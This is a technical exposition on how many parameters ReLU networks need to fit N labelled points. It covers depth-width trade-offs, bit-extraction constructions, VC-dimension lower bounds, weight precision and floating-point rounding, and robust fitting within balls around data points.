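The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times". If δ shrinks like a power of N and the number of labels is fixed, the right side is of order N log N. In a very wide network, where log W is also of order log N, the two logarithms cancel and W²L² is at most of order N. In a network of constant width, log W is constant, so the bound on W²L² is of order N log N.

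Without the logarithms, the rule is W²L² ≈ N, or W·L ≈ √N. Dividing W²L² by L gives the parameter count:

P ≈ W²L ≈ N/L.

For a million points, the rule gives the following shapes, next to the shapes that arbitrary real-valued labels require, where W²L ≈ N:

| Width | Layers, real-valued labels | Parameters | Layers, finitely many labels | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
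| 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

With finitely many labels, halving the width requires only twice as many layers, not four times as many, so the number of parameters falls by half. Every network in the fourth column has about 1,000 units, but the wide network has a million weights and the narrow one has 10,000.

In the first row, one layer stands for a small fixed number of layers, such as the two in the construction by Yun and colleagues, because a single hidden layer of 1,000 units cannot fit a million alternating labels.

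Constants and logarithms also matter greatly in the other rows. For a million points, the rule gives a product W·L of 1,000, but the actual network of width 22 has a product of 540,000. For a trillion points, the rule gives one million and the actual product is about 740 million. The hidden factor grows only from 540 to 740 while √N grows a thousandfold, so the rule approximates how the product scales but greatly underestimates its size. Counting arguments give a lower bound that matches the rule up to logarithmic factors.

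### Evenly spaced points need no stored inputs

Most of the digits in these networks describe where the points are. In the example with a million points, 63 digits per point describe its location and one or two give its label. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to N, the network can compute a point's place in its block instead of looking it up.

In *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2024), Yunfei Yang used this to fit any N labels, each with C possible values, at evenly spaced inputs with W²L² of order N log C. When there are only two possible values, W²L² is of order N at every width, without the factor log(1/δ).

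The second stage still finds the block, but it now outputs the query's position in that block instead of an integer that encodes the block's inputs. The position is the query minus the last point of the previous block. The third stage counts down from this position, subtracting 1 and reading one label at each step. A tent function that is 1 at 0 and 0 at every other whole number selects the label read when the count reaches 0.

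Suppose the inputs are 1 to 16, in blocks of four, and the points 5, 6, 7 and 8 have the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. For the query 7, the second stage outputs the position 7 − 4 = 3 and the label digits 0110. The third stage proceeds as follows:

| Step | Count | Tent | Label read | Added to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

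The last column is σ(tent + label − 1), and the total is 1, the label of point 7. The network doesn't need a projection, and it doesn't have to store the inputs, extract them or compare them with the query. For irregularly spaced points, the position is not a simple function of the query, so the network has to store the inputs and search through them.

The saving is large at realistic sizes. A lemma in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) covers yes-or-no labels at consecutive whole numbers. For any whole numbers a and b, a network of width 8a + 6 and depth 5b + 7 can fit any a²b² such labels. For a million points, a·b has to be 1,000:

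| a | b | Width | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 8,006 | 12 | 705 million |
| 100 | 10 | 806 | 57 | 36.4 million |
| 10 | 100 | 86 | 507 | 3.8 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 5,007 | 1.05 million |

The narrowest network has about half as many parameters as the single wide layer, and about a twelfth as many as Yang and Yang's network of width 22, which does not use the even spacing.

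Yang's theorem allows an even smaller network when most labels are zero. If M of the N points have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0, W²L² only has to be of order M(1 + log(N/M)), because the network stores the distance from each 1 to the next instead of every label. For 1,000 ones among a million points, this bound is about 11,000 instead of a million, so the product W·L falls by a factor of about ten.

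*Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021) applies the same idea to real-valued labels that change slowly. If neighbouring labels differ by at most ε, a network can fit all of them to within ε by fitting each label rounded down to a multiple of ε. From one point to the next, the rounded label rises by ε, falls by ε or stays the same, so two binary digits are enough to record each change. The network stores the first rounded label of each block in full and adds up the changes from there.

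Their network has width 16a + 30 and depth 6b + 10, and it fits a²b²⌊log₃(a + 2)⌋ points. The last factor is an earlier form of the log W in Yang and Yang's bound. When a = 1,000 and b = 1, this factor equals 6, so the network fits six million points.

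## Lower limits: when depth cannot save parameters

The constructions so far show that networks of certain sizes are large enough. Proving that a network is too small is harder, because the proof has to cover every possible setting of its weights. The usual method is to count labellings. N points with two possible labels have 2^N labellings, so a network that can produce fewer than 2^N of them cannot fit every labelling.

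### Counting the labellings a network can produce

Consider a network with a single adjustable weight, f(x) = σ(wx) − 1, which labels a point A if its output is positive and B otherwise. At the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output is positive when w is above 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. As w increases from 0, the labels of the three points change from BBB to BBA, then BAA, then AAA, so the network can produce four of the eight possible labellings. With N positive inputs, it can produce N + 1 of the 2^N labellings.

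For larger networks, the same idea works if we treat the inputs as fixed numbers and the weights as unknowns. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden units and no biases:

y = w₃σ(w₁x) + w₄σ(w₂x).

The signs of w₁x and w₂x determine which units are on. The output is 0, w₃w₁x, w₄w₂x or the sum of the last two. So for each input, the signs of five polynomials in the weights determine the sign of the output.

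In 1968, Hugh Warren proved a limit on how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can have. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, used the version in which M polynomials of degree at most D in P unknowns, with M at least P, have at most (8eDM/P)^P combinations of signs. With one unknown, the number is limited because the polynomials have at most DM roots between them, and a sign can change only at a root.

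The small network has four weights and 5N polynomials of degree at most 2, so it can produce at most (20eN)^4 labellings, or about (54N)^4. This is less than 2^N when N ≥ 46, so the network cannot shatter 46 points. It cannot shatter even three, because its output has the same sign for all positive inputs and the same sign for all negative ones. The counting argument is crude, but it gives a limit for any network without examining its weights.

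### How depth raises the limit

If each input needs s polynomials, comparing Warren's bound with 2^N gives

N ≤ 2P·log₂(8eDs).

The number of points N that a network with P parameters can shatter is at most about P times a logarithm, so N can be much larger than P only if s, the number of polynomials per input, or D, their maximum degree, is enormous. Depth makes s enormous, because the formula for a unit depends on which of the earlier units are on. For a ReLU network with U units, Bartlett and colleagues count fewer than 2·3^U polynomials per input, each of degree at most U + 1. The logarithm turns 3^U into a multiple of U, so N is at most of order PU. Every unit has at least one parameter, so N is at most of order P². With the explicit constants, no ReLU network with fewer than 558 parameters can shatter a million points, whatever its shape.

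Goldberg and Jerrum had already derived the P² limit from a more general theorem about computer programs. Suppose a program uses P stored real numbers to classify an input and takes at most t steps, each an exact arithmetic operation or a comparison. Each arithmetic step at most doubles the degree of the polynomials, and the comparisons create at most 2^t paths through the program. Both D and s are therefore at most 2^t, so the VC dimension is at most of order P·t. A neural network with P parameters takes on the order of P steps, so its VC dimension is at most of order P².

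Goldberg and Jerrum interpret the result as a limit on information: the amount a program can extract from a real number is at most proportional to the program's running time. Bit extraction runs into this limit, because one weight can store a million labels but the network needs layers to read them.

The theorem depends on which operations the program may use. It fails if the program can compute a sine in one step, because the sign of sin(xy) can then shatter arbitrarily large sets with a single parameter y. It also fails if the program can round a number down to a whole number in one step. A ReLU network can compute neither function exactly for all inputs.

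### Counting one layer at a time

Bartlett and colleagues get a tighter limit for networks of moderate depth by applying Warren's theorem to each layer in turn. The inputs to the first layer's units are linear in the weights, and their signs divide the space of weight settings into regions. Within a region, each first-layer unit stays either on or off for a given data point. The inputs to the second layer are therefore fixed polynomials of degree 2 in the weights, and their signs divide the region further.

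At layer i, the number of regions grows by a factor of at most

2(2eN·kᵢ·i/Pᵢ)^Pᵢ,

where kᵢ is the number of units in the layer and Pᵢ is the number of parameters in all layers up to and including it. The exponents add up to P₁ + P₂ + …, which is at most of order PL. Taking logarithms gives a VC dimension of at most order PL·log P.

A parameter near the input counts in the exponent of every later layer, while a parameter in the output layer counts only once. Two networks with the same depth and number of parameters can therefore have very different limits, depending on where the parameters are.

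A network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, needs at least order N/log N parameters to fit N arbitrary labels, however deep it is. Within a region of parameter space where one layer's outputs are constant, the next layer's weighted sums depend only on its own weights. Each parameter is then counted only once in bounding the VC dimension, which is at most of order P·log P for P parameters at any depth. ReLU networks can use fewer parameters because their units pass on real numbers with many digits.

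### A floor of √N parameters

A network that can fit every dataset of N separated points has a VC dimension of at least N. By the P² limit on VC dimension, where P is the number of parameters, it needs at least order √N parameters. By the layer-by-layer limit, a network of depth L needs at least order N/(L·log N).

For any fixed depth, the second bound is of order N/log N, so a network whose parameter count grows more slowly than that must get deeper as N grows. A network with about √N parameters needs depth at least of order √N/log N. This leaves at most order log N parameters per layer on average, which is why the network that Vardi and colleagues built is so narrow.

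Counting the labellings of a single set of points cannot raise the lower limit on parameters much further, because Bartlett and colleagues found a network that nearly reaches it. Its first layer has n weights, each storing m binary digits, and the remaining layers extract them. Each input selects one weight and one of its digits, and the network outputs that digit. The weights can store any yes-or-no labelling of the mn possible inputs. With n = 5,000 and m = 200, the network can fit every such labelling of a million points using 11,402 non-zero parameters and 1,002 hidden layers.

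The layer-by-layer count also has explicit constants, so it gives a minimum depth for each width. The table shows this minimum for a million points on a line, next to the depth of Yang and Yang's networks described earlier.

| Width | Hidden layers required by the count | Hidden layers in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 15 | 24,553 |
| 50 | 7 | 5,941 |
| 94 | 4 | 2,179 |
| 170 | 3 | 991 |

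The two columns agree up to logarithmic factors as N grows, but for a million points they differ by factors of 330 to 1,600. The logarithm weakens the counting bound by a factor of about 15 to 18, and the construction stores 63 digits per point and reads them in several stages. Nobody has shown which column is closer to the true minimum.

Vardi and colleagues show that a logarithmic factor is unavoidable when the number of possible labels, C, grows like a power of N. Their network then uses order √(N log N) parameters, and no network can use fewer, up to a constant. The proof splits each label into several yes-or-no labels. A label with 1,024 possible values has ten binary digits, so a network that fits a million points with such labels can, with a few more layers, compute any of the ten million digits from the point and the digit's position. The extended network is therefore subject to the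 lower bound for ten million yes-or-no labels. With only two possible labels, a factor of √(log N) remains between the lower bound and the construction.

### Real-valued labels

Depth no longer saves parameters when the labels can be arbitrary real numbers, as Madden showed with a volume argument. Yang and Yang get the precise minimum for ReLU networks, P ≥ N, by comparing dimensions instead of volumes. For fixed inputs, the lists of outputs that a network with P parameters can produce form a set of dimension at most P. This set must contain an N-dimensional cube of labels, so P must be at least N.

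The proof uses only one set of inputs, so spreading the inputs out does not help. But it doesn't apply to finite label sets, because the C^N possible lists of labels are isolated points, and a one-dimensional curve can pass through any finite number of points.

The saving fades gradually as the number of labels grows. Yang and Yang's layer-by-layer count for C labels gives

N ≤ P + (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_{L+1})·log(4eN)/log C,

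where P_{L+1} = P includes the output layer. The second term is the most that depth can add. It shrinks as C grows, and for a fixed network it vanishes in the limit, which leaves N ≤ P. Exact fitting with infinitely many possible labels therefore takes N parameters even if the labels are all whole numbers, which do not fill a cube.

### Points that nearly coincide

Depth also cannot save parameters if the points may be arbitrarily close together, even when there are only two labels. In *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, Sontag (1997) proved that certain classes of analytic functions with P parameters cannot shatter some sets of 2P + 2 points, and he proved a slightly weaker version for piecewise analytic functions. According to Siegel, it follows that neural networks with piecewise polynomial activations such as the ReLU need at least (N −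 1)/2 parameters to fit every set of N distinct points, which is 500,000 parameters for a million points.

The network still cannot shatter these sets after each point moves slightly, whereas straight lines can shatter three collinear points once one of them moves off the line. In *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, Sontag had earlier defined a measure that ignores such exceptional sets, the largest n for which every set of n points is arbitrarily close to one that the class can shatter. For straight lines in the plane, this measure is 3, the same as the VC dimension. For deep ReLU networks, it is at most 2P + 1, while the VC dimension can be of order P².

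Sontag's theorem gives no information about how close together the points in the bad sets are. Siegel showed that a ReLU network needs at least N/6 parameters once δ, the guaranteed minimum distance between points, is below e^(−cN), for some constant c.

Siegel's proof starts with T evenly spaced points on a line, where T is much larger than N, and groups them into T/2 neighbouring pairs. It then takes N/2 of the pairs and requires the network's output to be positive at the left point of each and negative at the right point.

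Eight points form four pairs, and there are six ways to pick two of the pairs. Suppose the network's output changes sign at most three times along the line. It can then go from positive to negative within at most two pairs, since it has to return to positive in between. Each function the network computes therefore fits only one of the six choices, so to fit all six, the network must be able to produce six different sign patterns on the eight points.

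With 8,000 points there are 4,000 pairs and 7,998,000 ways to pick two of them. The network's output can still change sign only three times, so each function again works for only one choice, and the network needs almost eight million sign patterns. In general, the number of patterns it needs grows like T^(N/2) as the grid gets finer.

Warren's theorem limits the number of patterns the network can produce on the grid, and this limit grows like T^P. If T is large enough, P must be close to N/2 or more. A precise comparison must also include the number of sign changes and the number of polynomials per input. In a ReLU network, the logarithms of these two quantities are at most a constant times P. If P is below N/6, T = e^(cN) is large enough to make both logarithms small compared with log T, which leads to a contradiction.

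If c were 1, the theorem would apply to a thousand points only if they were within about 10^(−434) of one another. Points in real data are never nearly this close together, but the theorem also limits how accurately networks can approximate functions. Siegel considers functions of one variable whose total rise and fall is at most 1. Such a function can have N spikes of height about 1/(2N), as narrow as we like, at points that the network cannot shatter. If the spikes point up or down in a pattern that the network cannot produce, its error is at least about 1/(2N) at some spike. A network with P parameters fails on some set of about 6P points, so its worst-case error is at least of order 1/P. By contrast, for functions whose slope is at most 1 everywhere, very deep networks reach an error of order 1/P².

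### Between wide gaps and tiny ones

Yang and Yang extended Siegel's argument to any separation and any number of labels. In place of positive and negative outputs, they give the left point of each pair a label from the lower half of the possible labels and the right point one from the upper half. They combine this with the requirement that the network produce all C^N labellings of a fixed set. Any network that fits every such dataset must then satisfy two bounds, up to constants:

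W²L ≳ min{N, log(1/δ) + √(N log C)}

W²L² ≳ max{N log C/(log N + log C), min{N, log²(1/δ)}}.

The log²(1/δ) term comes from the second of two cases. If the network has few linear pieces compared with the number of possible positions, its parameters must encode where the points are, and W²L² is at least of order N. Otherwise it has many pieces. Since it can have at most (W + 1)^L, W·L must be at least of order log(1/δ), so W²L² is at least of order log²(1/δ).

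Yang and Yang prove the bounds for points on a line. The bounds hold in any dimension, because the points may all lie along one axis, but they require δ to be small enough for N points to fit on the interval from −1 to 1. A million images can be much farther apart than that. The bounds that depend on δ don't apply to such data, which leaves only the √N lower bound.

The next table compares these lower bounds with the sizes of the constructed networks, for a fixed input dimension:

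| Separation and labels | Constructed networks | Lower bound | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/δ and C both grow like powers of N | W²L² ≈ N log N/log W | W²L² ≳ N | none for very wide networks |
| 1/δ grows like a power of N, C is fixed | W²L² ≈ N log N/log W | W²L² ≳ N/log N | log N for very wide networks |
| log(1/δ) and log C are at most of order (log N)^k | W²L² ≲ N(log N)^k/log W | W²L² ≳ N/log N | at most (log N)^k for very wide networks |
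| log(1/δ) or log C is at least of order N | W²L ≈ N | W²L ≳ N | none |

"Very wide" means that W grows like a power of N. In the first row, the lemma by Vardi and colleagues also closes the gap for constant-width networks, because their W²L² is proportional to P² and must be at least of order N log N.

The table leaves out separations between the third and fourth rows, where the gap is much larger than a logarithm. Suppose there are two labels and writing down δ takes T binary digits, with T at least of order log N. The narrow construction then uses order √(NT) parameters, and the lower bound is of order T + √N, up to a maximum of N. For a million points, without constant factors, this gives:

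| Digits in δ | Narrow construction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 173,000 | 31,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

When T is about √N, as in the second row, the construction uses order N^(3/4) parameters, but the lower bound is only √N. These bounds do not determine how quickly the saving from depth disappears as the points move closer together.

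### When depth saves parameters

The number of parameters that depth saves depends on the datasets the network has to fit. The table gives the order of the parameter count for ReLU networks with a fixed input dimension. "Shallow" means one hidden layer in the first row and one or two in the other rows.

| What the network must fit | Shallow network | Very deep network | Saving from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
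| Evenly spaced points with alternating labels | N | log N | exponential |
| Any labels from a fixed finite set, with δ shrinking like a power of N | N | √N, up to logarithms | about quadratic |
| Any real-valued labels, exactly | N | N | at most a constant factor |
| Any two-way labels, with δ below e^(−cN) or no minimum separation | N | N | at most a constant factor |

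## Precision: where the information goes

The parameter counts so far treat every weight as one item, however many digits it has. This makes the network with about √N parameters look far smaller than a wide layer. Most of the difference disappears when we count the bits in the weights instead.

### Counting the settings of the weights

A weight with B binary digits has at most 2^B possible values. A fixed architecture with P such weights therefore has at most 2^(PB) settings, and each setting computes one function. To fit all 2^N two-way labellings of N points, the architecture must satisfy

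PB ≥ N.

For a million points and 16-bit weights, P is at least 62,500. With C possible labels, the right side becomes N·log₂C, so 1,000 classes raise the minimum to about 623,000. The argument doesn't depend on the network's depth or activation function, so the bound holds for any arrangement of layers.

Vardi and colleagues prove a version of the bound for networks measured by their number of non-zero weights. If the designer can also choose which units to connect, the list of connections can store data too. Identifying the two units that a connection joins takes up to 2·log₂U bits in a network with U units, which leads to a VC dimension of at most order PB + P·log P. For a million points and 16-bit weights, a free choice of connections could lower the minimum from 62,500 weights to about 22,000. If the connections are the same for every dataset, the P·log P term disappears.

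A network with N^(1−ε) parameters therefore needs weights with at least order N^ε digits, for any ε between 0 and 1/2. To fit a million points, 100,000 weights need at least 10 digits each, 10,000 weights need 100, and 1,000 weights need 1,000. Using more digits than this doesn't help a ReLU network much, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters is at most order P².

### Shorter weights, more of them

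Vardi and colleagues also prove that, for any B up to √N, a network with weights of about B digits can fit N separated points with about N/B parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

The construction divides the sorted points into subsets of B² points, builds a narrow network with about B layers for each subset, and connects these networks end to end. Each network passes on the query and a running total, adding the query's label to the total if the query is in that network's subset and 0 otherwise. With N/B² subsets and about B layers for each, the chain has about N/B layers of constant width.

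The depth-limited network from earlier uses the same small networks, but side by side. For a million points with 63 digits per input, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Layers | Width | Non-zero parameters | Digits in one block's input integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, blocks of 125 points | 47,879 | 12 | 0.6 million | 7,875 |
| 100 networks side by side, blocks of 13 | 4,797 | 1,200 | 5.8 million | 819 |
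| 100 networks end to end, blocks of 13 | 479,700 | about 12 | 5.8 million | 819 |

One of the last two networks is a hundred times deeper than the other, but both have the same number of parameters because their weights are equally long. With weights a tenth as long, either network would need about ten times as many parameters. Depth reduces the number of parameters only by providing enough layers to decode long weights, and adding more layers than that doesn't reduce it further.

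Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, find the same trade-off in a harder problem, where the network must also return the right label throughout a small ball around each data point. As the balls grow, the number of parameters in their construction rises from order √N to order N, and the digits per weight fall from order √N to a constant, ignoring logarithms. The total number of digits stays at order N, which matches the limit. For still larger balls, their construction uses order N digits per weight, far more than counting requires.

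### A weight with 14,112 digits

The weights of the √N network are even longer with the block sizes that Vardi and colleagues chose. For a million evenly spaced points on a line, a single weight holds the inputs of 224 points in 14,112 binary digits, or about 4,250 decimal digits. Only about 20,000 of the network's roughly 0.7 million non-zero weights depend on the dataset. The rest are used to find the block, read the digits and compare the results, and they are the same for every dataset of that size and separation.

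Adding up the digits that hold the data gives a different ranking from the parameter count. The table is for a million points with two labels:

| Network | Numbers that hold data | Digits in each | Total digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide layer, evenly spaced points | 1,000,000 | 3 | 3 million |
| Narrow deep network, evenly spaced points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Narrow deep network, any separated points | 4,465 | 14,112 | 63 million |

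In the wide layer, each output weight is a change of slope. If the labels are 0 and 1 and each breakpoint sits on the previous data point, this change is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so storing it takes three binary digits. The breakpoints do not depend on the labels. The last network also stores the inputs, and its labels add a million digits to the 63 million. A wide layer for irregularly spaced points also has to store their positions, as breakpoints.

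So the deep networks store at least as much information as the data requires, and the one for irregular points stores 64 times as much as the labels alone. They keep the information in the many digits of a few weights and use layers to extract it. The wide layer spreads the same labels over a million weights and leaves most of their digits unused.

Changing the network's shape does not change this total. In Yang and Yang's networks for a million points, widening the layers from 22 to 170 units shortens a block's input integer from 7,812 digits to 1,260. But the network then has about six times as many blocks, so the inputs still take 63 million digits. Yang and Yang caution that reading so many digits needs high precision and may be sensitive to numerical errors.

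### What rounding does

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) list the common formats in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, a 32-bit number has 24, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular in machine learning, has 8.

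Suppose a weight holds the eight labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 as the binary integer 10110111, which is 183. Rounding to four significant binary digits gives 10110000, or 176, so the last three labels become 0. Rounding can also change the leading digits. The labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 make 10111011, or 187, which rounds up to 11000000, or 192. The carry changes the second, third and fourth labels, and six of the eight are wrong in total.

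The 14,112-digit weight stores its block's inputs in order, with the first input in the leading digits. Rounding the weight to 53 significant digits cuts about ten digits off the first input and replaces the other 223 inputs with zeros. The network returns a label only when a stored input matches the query, so even if the rest of the arithmetic is exact, it now outputs 0 for nearly every point. With random labels, this is right about half the time.

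The rest of the arithmetic fails too. To read digits by folding, the network starts from two copies of the stored number that differ by 2^(−14,114) and later multiplies their difference by a huge factor. In 53-digit arithmetic both copies round to the same number, so the difference is zero and every digit reads as 0. Park, Hwang and colleagues give a small example. The expression (1/t) × (1 + t − 1) should equal 1, but when t is tiny, a computer rounds 1 + t to 1 and returns 0.

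### Everything in one integer

Some networks with other activation functions store the whole dataset in one number. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, show that d + 1 hidden units can approximate any continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube to any accuracy. For d ≥ 2, they prove that no network with fewer hidden units can do this, whatever its depth. Their activation function for this result is a lookup table that lists the digits of every integer.

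They also give a version with a simpler activation function, which computes 2^t − 1 for negative t and rounds t down to a whole number otherwise. It works as an exact fit too. Take the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 at the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, and store them as

A = 1·1 + 0·2 + 1·4 + 1·8 = 13.

The label at position r is ⌊A/2^r⌋ − 2⌊A/2^(r+1)⌋. For A = 13, this gives ⌊6.5⌋ − 2⌊3.25⌋ = 6 − 6 = 0 at position 1 and ⌊3.25⌋ − 2⌊1.625⌋ = 3 − 2 = 1 at position 2, both correct. With one input, the network has four hidden units. One finds the position, one computes 2^(−r), and two carry out the rounded divisions.

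This network has ten parameters whether it fits four points or a million evenly spaced points with two labels, but for a million points A has up to a million digits. The parameter count alone therefore does not measure how much the network stores. A ReLU network cannot keep its parameter count fixed as the number of points grows, because it needs more layers to read more digits.

Cheng and colleagues also count the digits needed to approximate functions of d variables whose slope stays below a fixed limit. An error of at most ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) digits in the worst case, and their best construction uses at most a constant times that. In two dimensions, halving the error therefore multiplies the digits by about four, even though the network stays the same size. They tested the lookup network on six functions using exact arithmetic, with stored integers of up to about ten million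 digits. At some 3,000 test points per function, every error was below the target. They say their results concern what networks can represent, not practical training.

### What survives at 4 to 16 bits

Practitioners commonly train in 16-bit formats and compress finished models to 8 or 4 bits. For a million points, the table gives the minimum number of parameters from the counting argument. The last column is a rough estimate for a network that combines a wide layer with digit reading.

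| Digits per weight | Minimum, two labels | Minimum, 1,000 classes | Combined network, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 8 | 125,000 | 1.2 million | 0.76 million |
| 16 | 62,500 | 0.62 million | 0.39 million |
| 32 | 31,250 | 0.31 million | 0.22 million |

The combined network fits evenly spaced points and packs their labels into integers, one for each block of 4, 8, 16 or 32 labels. Its wide layer has two breakpoints per block and outputs the block's integer and starting position. This takes three parameters per breakpoint, not counting input weights of 1. A narrow stack then extracts the labels from the integer, using about five layers of 14 units for each label in a block.

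The plain wide layer has two million parameters, so the combined network uses a quarter fewer at 4 digits and about four fifths fewer at 16. This estimate is generous because it assumes exact arithmetic between layers and allows 20 digits for each breakpoint, which are needed to distinguish a million positions. The plain wide layer's breakpoints also need 20 digits each.

If each weight has a fixed precision of B bits, the minimum number of parameters is N/B, so the possible saving no longer grows with N. This minimum exceeds √N once N is larger than B², which is 256 points for 16-bit weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a trillion points, √N is one million, but 16-bit weights need at least 62.5 billion parameters.

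A network can build a long weight out of short ones by using each layer to multiply the number so far by 2^16 and add the next 16 bits. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) proves that depth can replace precision in this general sense for ReLU networks that approximate functions of one variable. Its lower bound on the error combines limits from memory, VC dimension and numerical precision, each of which applies over a different range of bits per weight.

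The exchange brings the parameter count back up. One 14,112-digit integer takes 882 pieces of 16 digits, and all 4,465 input integers take 3.9 million pieces, nearly twice as many numbers as the wide layer has. For evenly spaced points, only the labels need storing, which takes 62,500 pieces. That is exactly the minimum, but the network also needs parameters to select and read the pieces.

Short weights are also not enough if the values passed between layers are short. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so a single unit cannot give a million points different values. The √N network passes every input through one unit in its first layer, so in 16-bit arithmetic most of a million points would share a value with another point there.

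Park, Hwang and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with order N parameters can fit any N input-output pairs when every input, weight and intermediate result is a rounded floating-point number, under a mild condition on the inputs. The proof needs at least ten bits per number, so it covers bfloat16 and the standard 16- to 128-bit formats but not 8-bit or 4-bit ones. In their setting, a label can be any number in the same format as the weights. If that format has B bits, a network with P parameters can fit every possible set of N labels only if PB ≥ NB, so P must be at least N at any depth.

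## How constructed networks behave away from the data

An exact fit determines a network's output only at the N data points. A wide layer that joins neighbouring data points with straight segments gives moderate values between them. The network with about √N parameters returns 0 at almost every input that is not a data point, but in some very thin strips its output jumps between labels an extremely large number of times.

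### Between the points of the √N network

For a million evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, the network's first unit stretches the line by a factor of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. Neighbouring points then lie 3.5 × 10¹² apart, but the network matches an input to a stored point only within a window two units wide around that point. A new input has less than one chance in a trillion of landing in such a window, and outside the windows the output is 0. If the true label were 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half, the network would fit all million points but misclassify half of all new inputs.

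The network's output rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of about 10¹⁹ at the edge of a window around a point with label 1. Straight segments joining such closely spaced points would have slopes of at most 500,000.

The strips lie at the ends of the blocks. Just past the last point of a block, the block's detector falls from 1 to 0 over half a unit, and on this ramp the search stage receives a fraction of the stored integer. In the four-point example, block 1 holds the points 3 and 6, the input integer 54 and the label integer 2, and its ramp runs from 7 to 7.5:

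| Query | Detector | Input integer received | Second stored input | Second label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 54 = 0011 0110 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.139 | 0.72 | 39 = 0010 0111 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.167 | 0.67 | 36 = 0010 0100 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.287 | 0.43 | 23 = 0001 0111 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0 = 0000 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reports a match whenever the last four binary digits of a query encode 7, even though none of these queries is a data point. Folding makes this possible because the zigzag that reads the i-th digit has slope 2^i, so the late digits change many times while the early ones barely change.

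In the construction of Vardi and colleagues, which uses 14,112-digit integers, the last stored input runs through all its possible values roughly 2^14,000 times on a single ramp about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ wide in the original units. The output can switch between 0 and 1 about as often.

### Asking for the right label in a whole ball

Robust fitting rules out such behaviour near the data by requiring the network to return each data point's label at every input within a distance μ of that point. Balls of radius μ around differently labelled points must not touch, so μ must be less than ε, half the smallest distance between such points. Kim and colleagues showed that the difficulty depends only on the robustness ratio κ = μ/ε, because scaling the whole dataset changes μ and ε by the same factor.

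They found three ranges. Up to logarithms, and leaving out d parameters for reading the input, the following counts are enough:

- For κ up to 1/(5N√d), √N parameters, as many as plain fitting needs.
- For κ between 1/(5N√d) and 1/(5√d), N·d^(1/4)·√κ parameters. In this range the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball.
- For κ above 1/(5√d), N·d²·κ⁴ parameters, which rises to Nd² as κ approaches 1.

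For a million points in 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Robustness ratio κ | Parameters that suffice | Parameters known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000002 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 32,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.02 | 450,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 625 million | 3,800 |
| close to 1 | 10 billion | 20,000 |

Robustness is known to require no larger a network only for very small balls around the data points. For larger balls, the network size needed is unknown. The two columns differ by a factor of about 500,000 in the last row.

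The construction for small κ adds a stage before the √N network. This stage projects the inputs to about log N coordinates, divides that space into equal cubes, numbers the cubes, and passes each input's cube number to the network as the query. All inputs in a cube get the same number, so a ball that lies inside one cube gets a single label. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot number the cubes correctly right next to their walls, and the grid has to be shifted until no ball touches a wall. Each ball rules out a share of the possible shifts proportional to its radius. With N balls, a suitable shift is guaranteed to exist only if the radius is below roughly 1/N of a cube's side, which gives the 1/N in the first threshold. The √d appears because the projection shrinks the distances between points but not the balls.

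For larger balls, the network fits the points in groups and shifts the grid differently for each group. Once κ exceeds about 1/√d, a projection to log N coordinates makes the balls overlap. The network then has to keep about κ²d coordinates, so its layers have about κ⁴d² weights each.

A wide first layer is unavoidable here. Suppose the origin has one label and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have another, so that ε is 1/2. If the first layer has m units, the input can move within a subspace of dimension at least d − m without changing any unit. Some point of this subspace lies within √(m/d) of one of the d labelled points. If κ is larger than √(m/d), some input in the ball around the origin has the same first-layer output as some input in the ball around that labelled point. In 100 dimensions, a network that begins with a single unit, as the √N network does, therefore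 fails on this dataset when κ exceeds 0.1.

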